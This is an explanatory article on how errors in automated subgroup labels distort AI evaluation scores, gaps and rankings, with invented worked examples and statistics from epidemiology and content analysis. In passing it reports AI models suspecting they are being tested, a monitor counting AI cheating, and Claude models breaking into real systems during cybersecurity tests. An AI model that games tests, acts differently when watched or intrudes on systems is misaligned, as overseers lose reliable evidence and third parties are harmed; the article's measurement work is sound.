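# The validity of automated subgroup labels in AI safety and capability evaluations

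## Subgroup labels in AI evaluations and where they come from

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of items (questions, prompts or whole conversations), scores each response and averages the scores. Many evaluations also report averages for parts of the set, such as medical questions, prompts in Korean, requests for help with a crime, or conversations in which the model appears to treat the exchange as a possible test. Evaluators call such a part a slice. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* defines a slice as a set of data samples with a common characteristic, and gives subgroup, subpopulation and stratum as synonyms. Items are assigned to slices by their subgroup labels, and the labeller is whatever assigns those labels. Sorting two million prompts by hand is impractical, so evaluators increasingly use keyword rules, trained classifiers and language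 models, all of which make mistakes.

Suppose an evaluation of 2,000 questions produces these (invented) results:

| Slice | Items | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 2,000 | 1,640 | 82% |
| Labelled medical | 200 | 122 | 61% |
| Everything else | 1,800 | 1,518 | 84% |

A hospital reading the middle row would conclude that the model is much weaker at medicine than at other subjects. That follows only if nearly all of the 200 items are medical questions and they resemble the medical questions that the labeller missed. A labeller that searches for drug names, for example, will collect pharmacology questions and miss most psychiatry questions. The labeller's definition of "medical" also has to match the hospital's. The table doesn't show whether any of these conditions holds.

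### Sources of labels

Often the benchmark's author supplies the label, though an AI model may have proposed it first. *PhysElite* (2026), a collection of olympiad physics problems, sorts its items into five subjects, including optics and thermodynamics. Where the source has clear chapters, the subject is taken from the chapter. Otherwise, three AI models each propose a subject, and human experts review the majority choice and make the final decision.

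Assigning labels by fixed rules takes fewer resources. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, counts a prompt as a long query if it exceeds 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and identifies refusals by searching for phrases like "I can't assist". The length rule can hardly be wrong about length, but the keyword rule can miss refusals that use phrases not on its list.

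A trained classifier learns the categories from examples. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, the 2025 paper that introduced the BenchHub collection, combines 54 benchmarks, about 839,000 items in total, and uses a small fine-tuned language model to tag each item by subject, skill and cultural focus. The training data included explanations that GPT-4o wrote for imaginary questions in each combination of categories, so what the classifier labels "science" or "culture" depends partly on GPT-4o.

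Evaluators can also give a language model a definition of the subgroup instead of training a classifier. For its creative-writing category, Chatbot Arena had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct check prompts against a short list of criteria, including originality and emotional or artistic expression.

Personal attributes are harder to label because evaluators usually can't observe them and use a proxy instead. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's models the same prompts with different first names for the user, using the names to represent two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. They acknowledge that names are not a reliable guide to these attributes. Strictly speaking, then, a difference between "women" and "men" in this design is a difference in how the models respond to names like Mary and names like John.

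Finally, the label may come from the tested model's own transcript. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a language model reads each transcript and answers YES or NO to whether the tested model reasoned that the user meant to test it. A subject label such as "optics" applies to a question whichever model answers it, but the set of transcripts labeled "suspicious" changes with each model and each run. Two models' scores on that subgroup are therefore scores on different items.

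### Wrong labels, wrong keys and wrong verdicts

People often run together three mistakes that could each spoil the 61%.

A wrong subgroup label puts an item in the wrong slice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a project that had Claude Haiku 4.5 assign categories to 635 benchmarks from their names alone. The model put one called "LLM-Stats" under mathematics, apparently taking "Stats" for statistics, and the project corrected the label to "general".

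A wrong answer key marks correct answers as incorrect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on statistics exams and flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. Manual review then confirmed two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam, enough to lower the score of a model that knew both answers by 8 percentage points. This check would miss a wrong key that matched a popular mistake. Keys can also be incomplete or ambiguous. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of the expert-written benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, lists these defects alongside incorrect answers, and separately from defects in the question or the worked solution.

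A wrong verdict comes from the outcome judge, the person or model that scores the response. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared an automated judge with human scorers on 200 responses to a safety benchmark, using a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The automated judge's scores averaged 0.693, and the human scores averaged 0.545. On 21 responses, the automated judge and the human scorers gave opposite scores, one 0 and the other 1.

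In the invented table, a wrong label moves a question to another row but doesn't change its mark, so the overall score stays at 82%. Wrong answer keys and wrong verdicts usually do change the overall score. Auditing that score therefore doesn't test the subgroup labels. The distinction also matters when language models fill more than one role. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used model judges to decide whether the tested model had misbehaved, and refined their instructions until the judges rarely disagreed with the human authors. That work supports the verdicts on behaviour, but it would not support a subgroup label that a model assigned to the same transcripts, such as whether the tested model suspected it was being tested.

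### The two-by-two table

To check a labeller, an evaluator compares its labels with reference labels, ideally from trained people working to a written definition. Suppose such people go through all 2,000 questions in the invented evaluation:

| | Truly medical | Truly other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled medical | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Labelled other | 40 | 1,760 | 1,800 |
| Total | 160 | 1,840 | 2,000 |

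Five rates describe this table.

| Rate | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that truly belong to the slice | 160 / 2,000 = 8% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | share of items labelled medical that truly are | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | share of truly medical items that the labeller finds | 120 / 160 = 75% |
| Specificity | share of truly other items that the labeller leaves out | 1,760 / 1,840 = 95.7% |
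| Negative predictive value (NPV) | share of items labelled other that truly are | 1,760 / 1,800 = 97.8% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 94%, but a labeller that never used the label "medical" would reach 92%. When a slice is rare, accuracy comes mostly from correctly leaving questions out of it. Here, accuracy is high even though two in five of the questions labelled "medical" are about something else.

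Precision also depends on prevalence, so a figure measured on one dataset doesn't apply to another with a different prevalence. With the same recall and specificity, this labeller's precision would rise to about 95% on a dataset where half the questions are medical and fall to about 15% on one where 1% are.

Chatbot Arena's creative-writing labels show the same pattern in a real system. The site reports 96.1% accuracy, 96.6% recall and 66.7% precision, so a third of the prompts labelled as creative writing were not creative writing according to the reference labels. The three rates imply that about 7.5% of the checked prompts belonged to the category and that the labeller put about 11% there. The reference labels came from GPT-4o-mini, with a further comparison against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates measure agreement between models and don't show how often a careful human reader would agree.

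The meaning of a classifier's quoted "accuracy" depends on how its labels were checked. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports a score of 0.871 for its classifier's subject labels, from a check that used 307 items across its categories. An item could have several subject labels, and the check counted it as correct if they included the source's own subject. The check didn't penalize surplus labels, so the figure is closer to recall than to accuracy. A second check was made deliberately harder by using only items with two or more subject labels, and it penalized both missing and surplus labels. The classifier's F1 score on this check, a kind of average of precision and recall, was 0.835 for the six broad subjects and 0.754 for the finer ones.

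Recall is hard to measure because it requires checking the items that the labeller did not flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company used an automated search to collect about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access, and found three break-ins to real systems among them. The search had missed a batch of transcripts in which the models also had access. Staff came across the batch weeks later, while preparing files for an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident.

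### What people conclude from slices

The simplest conclusion drawn from subgroup labels is a model's score on one subgroup, such as 61% on medical questions. The accuracy of that score depends on the labels' precision, because wrongly included items count toward the average, and on their recall to the extent that the missed items are easier or harder than the ones found.

A gap compares that score with the score on another slice or on the rest of the items, here 61% against 84%. The labels on both sides therefore matter, and NPV gives the share of "the rest" that is correctly labeled. In the invented example that share is 97.8%, so mislabeling mostly affects the medical side, as is typical when a slice is small.

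A ranking orders several models within a slice. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 models and found that 31 of the 105 pairs (29.5%) swapped places between the science slice and the art-and-sports slice. This matters to a buyer choosing a model for one of those subjects. Label errors that make scores badly wrong can leave a ranking unchanged, provided the misplaced items raise or lower every model's score by about the same amount. If two models are closely matched, though, a few misplaced items may decide their order.

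The fourth conclusion is about a slice's share of all items, so it comes entirely from the labels and uses no scores or outcome judge. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of a study of 1.5 million conversations, reports that most of them are about everyday tasks such as seeking information and practical guidance. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that 65.1% of its English items fall outside their benchmarks' advertised subjects.

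Misses lower a subgroup's labelled share, and false alarms raise it. The labelled share equals prevalence times recall divided by precision, which in the invented table is 8% × 0.75 / 0.60 = 10%. The labeller therefore overstated the number of medical questions even though it missed a quarter of them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a common caveat about an automated monitor for cheating by AI models. AISI asks readers to treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss cases. This is sound as long as there are fewer false alarms than misses. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but a detector that hasn't been revised in this way could just as well overcount.

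### Inconsistent labels and the wrong concept

The two-by-two table counts errors regardless of their cause, so an erratic labeller and a consistently wrong one can produce the same counts. The erratic labeller might call a question about insulin doses medical one day and "other" the next. The consistent one might file every question about diets and sick dogs under medicine because it applies a broader definition of the subject than the hospital's.

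Labelling the same items twice reveals inconsistent labelling, but not errors that a labeller makes consistently. Evaluators usually summarise the result with a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. *PhysElite* re-annotated 800 of its problems and found only five discrepancies in subject and seven errors in difficulty. But the re-annotation followed the original protocol, which assigns a mixed problem to the subject of its main reasoning challenge, so the low error rate doesn't help a reader who would classify such problems differently. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) offers similar support for its labels. It used one model to sort other models' free-form outputs into topics, informally checked about 200 labels, and then used two more models to relabel some 32,000 outputs. The broad pattern held,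 which is decent evidence of consistency, though all three models may make the same mistakes.

Models already have their own concepts of what a label means, and they may well share them. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) note that "you are awful at this" counts as toxic under a gaming platform's rules but not under a definition of hate speech that requires an attack on a protected group. In the experiments behind that essay, reported in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), they gave nine models definitions taken from the wrong dataset. Definitions limited to hate speech lowered the share of texts that the models labelled positive by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest definitions raised it by 9 to 13. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout. Accuracy was not a reliable sign of a wrong definition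 either. One of the hate-speech definitions cut the positive share by 7 points but scored slightly higher than the correct definition, 82.6% against 82.0%. Adding definitions and examples to the task description corrected only about a third of the models' initial errors.

A human and a model can define the same label in different but defensible ways, which produces different subgroups under one name. In *LearnOpt* (2026), a study of Indian medical entrance exams, a human annotator and a language model disagreed over which biology questions test "recall". The annotator applied the label to questions where success depends on knowing the fact. The model applied it to questions that make the candidate check several separate claims against memory.

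"Evaluation awareness", the usual name for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, has the same problem on a larger scale. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts remarks about a simulated environment and instructs the judge to flag doubtful cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* is stricter and counts recognition that a prompt comes from a benchmark only if the model also reasons that the user means to test it. Anthropic's definition for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), requires that the awareness shape "a substantive choice". By that standard, 43% of the company's audit transcripts qualified. The share in which the model merely suspected a test could be much higher, even if the labeller made no mistakes.

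## How label errors change a subgroup score

Even when everyone agrees on what "medical" means, a labeller will put some questions in the wrong slice. The labelled slice is then a mixture of true members and intruders, and its score is a weighted average of theirs:

observed score = precision × members' score + (1 − precision) × intruders' score

"Members" here means the true members that the labeller found. In the invented evaluation, where precision is 60%, the 61% score on "medical" questions could have come about in very different ways. Here are two:

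| | 120 true members | 80 intruders | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at medicine | 54 correct (45%) | 68 correct (85%) | 122 correct (61%) |
| Hard intruders | 90 correct (75%) | 32 correct (40%) | 122 correct (61%) |

In the "weak at medicine" case, the model is even worse at medicine than the hospital thinks, because easier questions from other subjects were labelled as medical and raised its score. In the "hard intruders" case, the model is fairly good at medicine, but the labeller included some unusually hard questions from other subjects. The reported gap between medicine and everything else is 23 percentage points in both cases. If the 40 medical questions that the labeller missed resemble the ones it found, the true gap is about 40 points in the first case and 8 in the second.

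### Errors unrelated to the score

The algebra is simplest when the model scores the same on questions wrongly included in the subgroup as on other nonmembers, and the same on missed members as on those the labeller found. Statisticians call such label errors nondifferential. In the "weak at medicine" case, for example, once you know whether a question is truly medical, its label doesn't help you predict whether the model got it right.

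Write m for the average score of all true members and o for the average score of all other items. In terms of precision (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV):

observed slice score = PPV × m + (1 − PPV) × o

observed score of the rest = (1 − NPV) × m + NPV × o

Subtracting one from the other gives

observed gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap

For the invented evaluation, the factor is 0.60 + 0.978 − 1, or about 0.58, so a true gap of 40 points is reported as 23. The factor is 1 when labels are perfect and 0 when they carry no information, since in the second case both labeled groups contain the same share of true members. Between these values, the gap shrinks but keeps its sign. Dividing the reported gap by the factor recovers the true gap, but only if the errors are nondifferential.

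The same expression appears in medicine. Krstajic (2016), in *Why comparing survival curves between two prognostic subgroups may be misleading*, showed that when a test sorts patients into high-risk and low-risk groups, the difference between the groups' survival rates equals PPV + NPV − 1. "Truly high-risk" here means that the patient did not survive to a chosen date, so the true gap is 100 points and the observed gap is the factor itself.

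Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, prove a matching limit for two groups whose membership a model guesses. When the errors are nondifferential, the measured gap is off by at most the true gap times the sum of the two groups' shares of wrong labels. The possible error therefore grows with the true gap. Zhu and colleagues advise trusting guessed labels only if the labeller is good and the true gap is small, but note that people often measure a gap because they already suspect a serious one.

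### Why small slices suffer most

Take a labeller whose recall and specificity are both 95%. As the slice gets rarer, precision falls and the observed gap shrinks with it:

| Prevalence | Precision | NPV | Observed gap as a share of the true gap | A true 20-point gap appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 90% | 18 points |
| 10% | 68% | 99.4% | 67% | 13 points |
| 2% | 28% | 99.9% | 28% | 6 points |

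Suppose a labeller is 95% accurate for both members and non-members of a subgroup that makes up 2% of a dataset. Of 10,000 items, 200 are true members, and the labeller finds 190 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 items, so non-members outnumber members in the flagged group by more than two to one. Almost all the unflagged items are labelled correctly, but the errors in the flagged group still shrink the measured score gap between the two groups by nearly three quarters.

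Perfect recall, which means finding all 200 members, would raise precision only from 28% to 29%, whereas raising specificity to 99% would raise it to 66%. Reaching 90% precision would require a specificity of about 99.8%, or one false alarm in roughly 460 nonmembers. Many harm categories and unusual behaviours are at least this rare, so the false-alarm rate is the most important number to check for them.

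Epidemiologists have studied this problem for decades. Their subgroup is the people exposed to some hazard, and their score is the disease rate. They often report a relative risk, which is the disease rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, so 1 means no difference. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated cohorts of 10,000 people with known relative risks, then added labelling errors. With 10% of people exposed, a baseline disease rate of 10% and a true relative risk of 2, missing a fifth of the exposed people lowered the average estimate only to 1.95, while wrongly counting a fifth of the unexposed people as exposed lowered it to 1.36. When half the cohort was exposed, the same error rates had the opposite ranking, with missed exposures lowering the estimate to 1.71 and false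 exposures lowering it to 1.83.

### Rankings within a slice

Nondifferential errors can also put the wrong model on top. Suppose model A scores 70 on questions that truly belong to a slice and 50 on the others, while model B scores 66 and 60. Model A is the better choice for this subject. With 60% precision, the labelled slice gives

model A: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62

model B: 0.6 × 66 + 0.4 × 60 = 63.6

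Model B now leads because it scores higher on the questions wrongly labeled as members. Model A leads by 4 points among true members and model B leads by 10 among nonmembers, so A stays ahead only if precision × 4 exceeds (1 − precision) × 10. That requires a precision above 10/14, or 71%. The 66.7% precision reported for Chatbot Arena's creative writing label would be too low.

In general, the order flips when precision drops below B's lead outside the slice divided by the sum of the two leads. If B led by only 1 point outside the slice, A would stay ahead until precision fell below 20%. If A led on both kinds of question, nondifferential error could not reverse the order. The risk of a reversal is greatest for a specialist model with a small advantage in its own subject and a large disadvantage elsewhere, and buyers would consult a subject ranking to find specialists.

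*Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (Prost, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) examines a similar comparison. In its example, a detector of toxic comments may treat comments about two demographic groups differently, and an evaluator wants to compare the groups within a single topic but has to rely on a classifier to identify the topic. The paper proves that, with nondifferential errors, the measured difference is off by at most twice the share of intruders. This worst-case limit can be very loose. With 40% intruders it is 80 points, while the error in the example of models A and B is 5.6 points (a true lead of 4 became a deficit of 1.6). The paper also derives tighter limits for cases where the labeller performs about equally well on both groups and the scores follow a similar pattern in each. Two models tested on the same items automatically meet the first condition, because they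 share the same labels. A and B differ on the second, since A loses 20 points outside the slice and B loses 6.

If two models answer the same items and the labels divide those items into two groups, nondifferential error shrinks both models' gaps by the same factor, so it doesn't change which gap is larger. However, Zhu and colleagues found a reversal in real data. They used last names to guess the race of people in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and compared two types of prediction model. Random forests had smaller racial disparities than decision trees with the guessed labels, but larger ones with recorded race. Some disparities were as low as 0.02 with the guessed labels but above 0.10 with recorded race. Chance or the use of more than two racial groups might explain the reversal. Otherwise, the labelling errors must have been related to the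 models' predictions.

### Errors related to the score

Label errors are differential if they are related to the score even among items with the same true membership. They can do serious damage when every label in the slice is right. Imagine a safety evaluation with 100 harmful prompts, in which a keyword rule finds the 60 blatant ones and misses 40 that are in disguise:

| | Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
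| Blatant, found by the rule | 60 | 95% |
| Disguised, missed by the rule | 40 | 55% |
| All harmful prompts | 100 | 79% |

The slice scores 95%, 16 points above the subgroup's true score, even though its precision is 100%. An auditor who read all 60 prompts in the slice would find no labeling errors, because the errors are all among the prompts that the rule did not flag.

Label errors can also widen the measured gap between subgroups. If the test set also contains 900 harmless prompts, of which the model refuses 5%, the true gap in refusal rates is 79 − 5 = 74 points. In the labelled data, the 40 disguised prompts are counted as harmless, which raises the harmless group's refusal rate to 7%. But leaving them out of the slice raises its rate from 79% to 95%, so the measured gap is 88 points. The shrinkage formula would have predicted 71. Label errors can also reverse rankings. A competing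 model that refuses 90% of the blatant prompts and 75% of the disguised ones has a true refusal rate of 84%, which is better than the first model's 79%, but on the labelled slice it scores 90% against the first model's 95%.

A labeller that never sees the responses can still make errors that are related to them. In *Reflection on modern methods* (2020), van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold list a similar belief, that errors in data collected before an outcome can't be related to it, among five myths about measurement error. Their example is a study that asks healthy people about their family history of a disease and then waits to see who gets it. People with a strong family history may remember it more accurately, and they are also more likely to fall ill, so the errors are related to the later outcome. Similarly, the keyword rule reads only the prompt, but blatant wording makes the rule more likely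 to flag a prompt and the model more likely to refuse it.

Differential errors can also hide an improvement. Suppose an update raises refusals from 95% to 96% on the blatant prompts and from 55% to 85% on the disguised ones, and changes nothing for harmless prompts. The true gap widens by 12.6 points. In the labelled data, the slice gains 1 point while "everything else", which contains the disguised prompts, gains 1.3, so the measured gap narrows slightly and the update appears not to have helped.

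Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-Differences Models*, study this problem in economics, where researchers often compare the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. They show that the effect on people who were affected but recorded as unaffected enters the estimate with a negative sign, so a policy that helped everyone it reached can look harmful. If the errors are nondifferential and a monotonicity condition also holds, the estimate is too small but has the right sign.

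In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) examined a real classifier with differential errors, Perspective, which is widely used to detect toxic comments. They compared its labels with human ones on 448,000 comments from news sites. Its accuracy was 92%, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment as toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The correlation was only 0.12. Even so, when they used the automated labels to study what predicts toxicity, the errors produced a false finding that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, a relationship they could not detect with the human labels. In another analysis, which used toxicity to help predict identity disclosure, the same errors hid a direct relationship between likes and disclosure.

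### When errors widen a gap or invent one

Researchers who admit that their labels are imperfect often add that the true difference must be at least as large as the measured one. This is the "bias toward the null" rule, and the shrinkage formula is one version of it. In *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026) still expect nondifferential error in studies of workplace and environmental hazards to bias estimates toward no effect on average, with a few exceptions.

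They also describe a case that shows the risk of relying on the rule. A study of silica dust and lupus, an autoimmune disease, estimated a relative risk of 0.4 when it inferred exposure from standard industry and occupation codes, which would mean silica protected workers. With detailed job histories, the estimate was 2.9. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded 1. Shrinkage alone could have moved the estimate from 2.9 toward 1, but not below 1.

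The rule requires more than nondifferential errors. Jurek and colleagues list other conditions, including that there are only two categories and that errors in the label are independent of errors in the other variables. Evaluations of AI models often violate both. The errors must also be exactly nondifferential. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which approximately nondifferential errors bias a result away from zero even though the other conditions hold.

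When a subgroup is rare, even a weak link between the labeller's errors and the model's errors can create a false gap in scores. In the earlier example of 10,000 items with 200 true members, assume the model scores 80% on both members and nonmembers. The labeller still wrongly flags 5% of nonmembers overall, but it now flags 4.5% of those the model gets right and 7% of those it gets wrong, perhaps because confusingly worded questions are hard for both. The model then scores 74% on the flagged items and 80% on the rest. Labelling errors cause this entire 6-point gap, but an ordinary check of precision and recall would not reveal the cause.

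The shrinkage formula compares one slice with everything outside it. When an evaluator compares two slices out of several, label errors can bring in items from a third and create a false gap. Suppose a model scores 80% on biology, 80% on chemistry and 40% on physics, and a quarter of the questions labelled chemistry are really physics. The measured chemistry score is then 70%. The gap between chemistry and physics shrinks from 40 points to 30, in line with the formula, but a 10-point gap appears between chemistry and biology, even though the model is equally good at both.

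Hempenius, Groenwold and colleagues (2021), in *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology*, simulated the same effect with two drugs that each double the risk of a side effect, from 10% to 20%. Pharmacy records count people as users even if they collect a drug but never take it. If such people make up 20% of one drug's recorded users and 40% of the other's, the observed risks are 18% and 16%. The second drug's risk appears about 11% lower, although the two drugs are equally risky. Comparisons between two harm categories have the same problem when the labeller is more precise for one than the other.

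When labels such as "easy" and "hard" are made by dividing a scale, even random errors in the underlying difficulty estimate produce differential label errors. The easy questions mislabelled "hard" will mostly be those just below the cut-off, which are harder than the average easy question. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* reports a similar pattern in simulated diagnostic tests. After random error was added to the test values, the share of results in the wrong category seemed to differ between infected and uninfected individuals.

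Some labellers read the model's reply as well as the prompt, and a refusal is a strong hint that the request was harmful. This can bias the score. Suppose a model refuses half of 100 harmful prompts and half of 100 harmless ones, and the labeller is misled by a fifth of the refusals of harmless prompts and a fifth of the answers to harmful ones. It then labels 10 refused harmless prompts as harmful and 10 answered harmful prompts as harmless. The model now appears to refuse 60% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones, when the true rate is 50% for both. The labeller's precision and recall are both 90%, which most people would consider good.

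An evaluator may ask a single language model to read each transcript and record both whether the tested model suspected a test and whether it misbehaved. If the labelling model misunderstands a transcript, it may get both answers wrong. Epidemiologists call such errors dependent. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, a study of vaccine effectiveness, defines them as errors in one variable whose probability depends on whether the other variable is recorded correctly. Its example is a study that takes both vaccination and illness from medical records that are sparse for some patients. Cooper and colleagues mention people who report both their exposure and their illness in one questionnaire.

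Label errors can change a subgroup score a lot even when each answer looks fine by itself. For example, a tested model might suspect a test in 200 of 2,000 transcripts and misbehave 10% of the time whether or not it is suspicious. The automated reader labels the transcripts correctly except for a random 5%, where it always answers yes both to whether the model suspected a test and to whether it misbehaved.

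| | Transcripts | Recorded as misbehaving | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled suspicious | 290 | 119 | 41% |
| Everything else | 1,710 | 171 | 10% |

Of the 290 transcripts labelled suspicious, 90 are mislabelled, and the reader has recorded misbehaviour in all 90. The 31-point difference in recorded misbehaviour between the two groups is entirely an artefact of the reader's errors. Separate audits of the two labels would not reveal this. They would show that the reader has perfect recall and 95% specificity for both, and that its errors about suspicion are unrelated to whether the model really misbehaved. If a different reader assigned each label and their errors were independent, the recorded misbehaviour rate would be 14.5% in both groups, which is too high but creates no false gap. Two language models may find the same transcripts confusing, though, so using a second model reduces the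 problem without necessarily removing it.

Label errors can exaggerate a subgroup gap when an analyst has no scores for individual items and infers the gap from how benchmarks' overall scores vary with their share of medical questions. Suppose a model scores 50% on medical questions and 80% on others. It then scores 74% on a benchmark that is 20% medical and 62% on one that is 60% medical. With correct labels, the 12-point drop over a 40-point difference in medical share implies the true gap of 30 points. If the labeller's recall and specificity are both 80%, the labelled shares are 32% and 56%. The same 12-point drop now corresponds to a 24-point difference in share, so the implied gap rises to 50 points. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains this effect for studies that compare disease rates between populations. Nondifferential error biases results toward zero when the data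 concern individuals and away from zero when they concern whole groups.

The rule applies to the average over many repetitions of a study, so a single result can still be too high by chance. In one of Jurek and colleagues' simulations, the true relative risk was 1.5 and the average estimate was 1.28. But 19% of runs gave an estimate above 1.5, and 9% gave one below 1, suggesting an effect in the wrong direction. The baseline disease rate was only 1%, so each estimate rested on few cases, as a misbehaviour rate in a small subgroup does.

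These exceptions have long been in the literature but have had little effect on practice. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, 19% stated explicitly that classification errors might affect their results, and only one study used a method to correct for those errors.

### More items do not help

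With automated labels, an evaluator can easily enlarge a slice from 200 items to 20,000. This reduces the random error in its score, but the share of intruders stays the same. Here is the comparison between models A and B again, where A truly leads by 4 points and the labelled slice has 60% precision. The intervals treat the two models' scores as independent:

| Items in the labelled slice | Expected lead of A over B | 95% confidence interval |
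|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.6 | −11.1 to 7.9 |
| 2,000 | −1.6 | −4.6 to 1.4 |
| 20,000 | −1.6 | −2.5 to −0.7 |

With 200 items, the interval includes the true value of 4, but the evaluator can't tell which model is better. With 2,000, the interval excludes the true value but still includes a tie. With 20,000, the evaluator gets a statistically significant result in favour of the wrong model.

A large number of observations does not compensate for measurement error, and van Smeden and colleagues discuss the belief that it does as another myth. More data can restore the precision lost to noisy measurements, although this may take 50 times as many observations when the measurements are unreliable, but it does not remove the bias. Confidence intervals on subgroup scores normally reflect only the number of items and the spread of the scores, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the items belong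 in the slice. An evaluator with money for more work would usually learn more by having people check a few hundred labels, including some from outside the slice, than by adding thousands of items sorted by the same labeller.

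## Agreement standards from content analysis

People who check labels can be as inconsistent as the labeller they are checking, so their own labels need testing too. Content analysis has rules for this. Researchers in this field sort newspapers, broadcasts and other messages into categories and draw conclusions from the results. They call the sorting "coding" and the people who do it "coders". Before they trust the data, they want evidence that other coders would have produced much the same labels.

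### The codebook procedure

A content analysis project starts with a codebook, which defines each category, gives examples and explains how to handle cases likely to cause doubt. For a medical slice, it would state whether a question about a sick dog belongs. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of text-analysis software, the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff says coders should follow identical written instructions and work without discussing the task. Their qualifications should be common enough that other people could replace them, and researchers should document any training the coders received.

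Breaking these rules tends to inflate measured agreement. Close colleagues who discuss the hard cases will agree more often than strangers would, partly because they share understandings that are not in the codebook. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe researchers in their own field adding rules during labelling or using long-term collaborators as coders.

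Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, turn the requirements into a sequence of steps. Coders practise informally while the researchers refine the codebook, then label about 30 items as a pilot test. If they agree well enough, they move on to the full set, and at least two of them independently label a shared sample of it, usually 50 to 300 items. The researchers report how they drew this sample, how many hours of training the coders had and how they resolved disagreements.

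They should also report agreement separately for each variable, because an average can hide a low figure. If coders reach 0.95 on subject, 0.95 on language and 0.50 on difficulty, the average is a respectable 0.80, but the difficulty labels are too unreliable for comparing "easy" and "hard" questions. Many researchers skip these steps. Lombard and colleagues reviewed 200 content analyses from the 1990s and found that 69% reported any check of agreement. Of those, 41% gave a figure for at least one specific variable.

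When a language model assigns the labels, its prompt serves as the codebook. An evaluator who rewords the prompt until the model matches the human labels on one sample needs a fresh sample to measure agreement, because the final wording may fit only that first sample. The usual sample sizes are also too small for many slices in AI evaluations. If a harm category makes up 2% of the evaluation prompts, a random sample of 300 will contain about six from that category, too few to estimate agreement reliably.

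### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two labellers will agree on some items by luck, and the fewer the categories, the more often this happens. Content analysts therefore use coefficients that correct for chance. Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is what two labellers would reach if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means agreement below it.

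Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

To find chance disagreement, the researcher pools all the labellers' labels and calculates how often two labels drawn from the pool would differ.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into two categories. If the categories were "medical" and "other", their labels would produce these counts:

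| | Owen: medical | Owen: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg: medical | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meg: other | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten items, so observed agreement is 0.60. Meg labels 20% of the items "medical" and Owen labels 40% "medical". By chance, they would both choose "medical" for 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of items and both choose "other" for 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so chance agreement is 0.56.

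kappa = (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.09

For alpha, observed disagreement is 0.40. The 20 pooled labels comprise six "medical" and 14 "other", so two drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19) = 0.442.

alpha = 1 − 0.40 / 0.442 = 0.095

Both coefficients show that 60% agreement is barely better than chance in this case.

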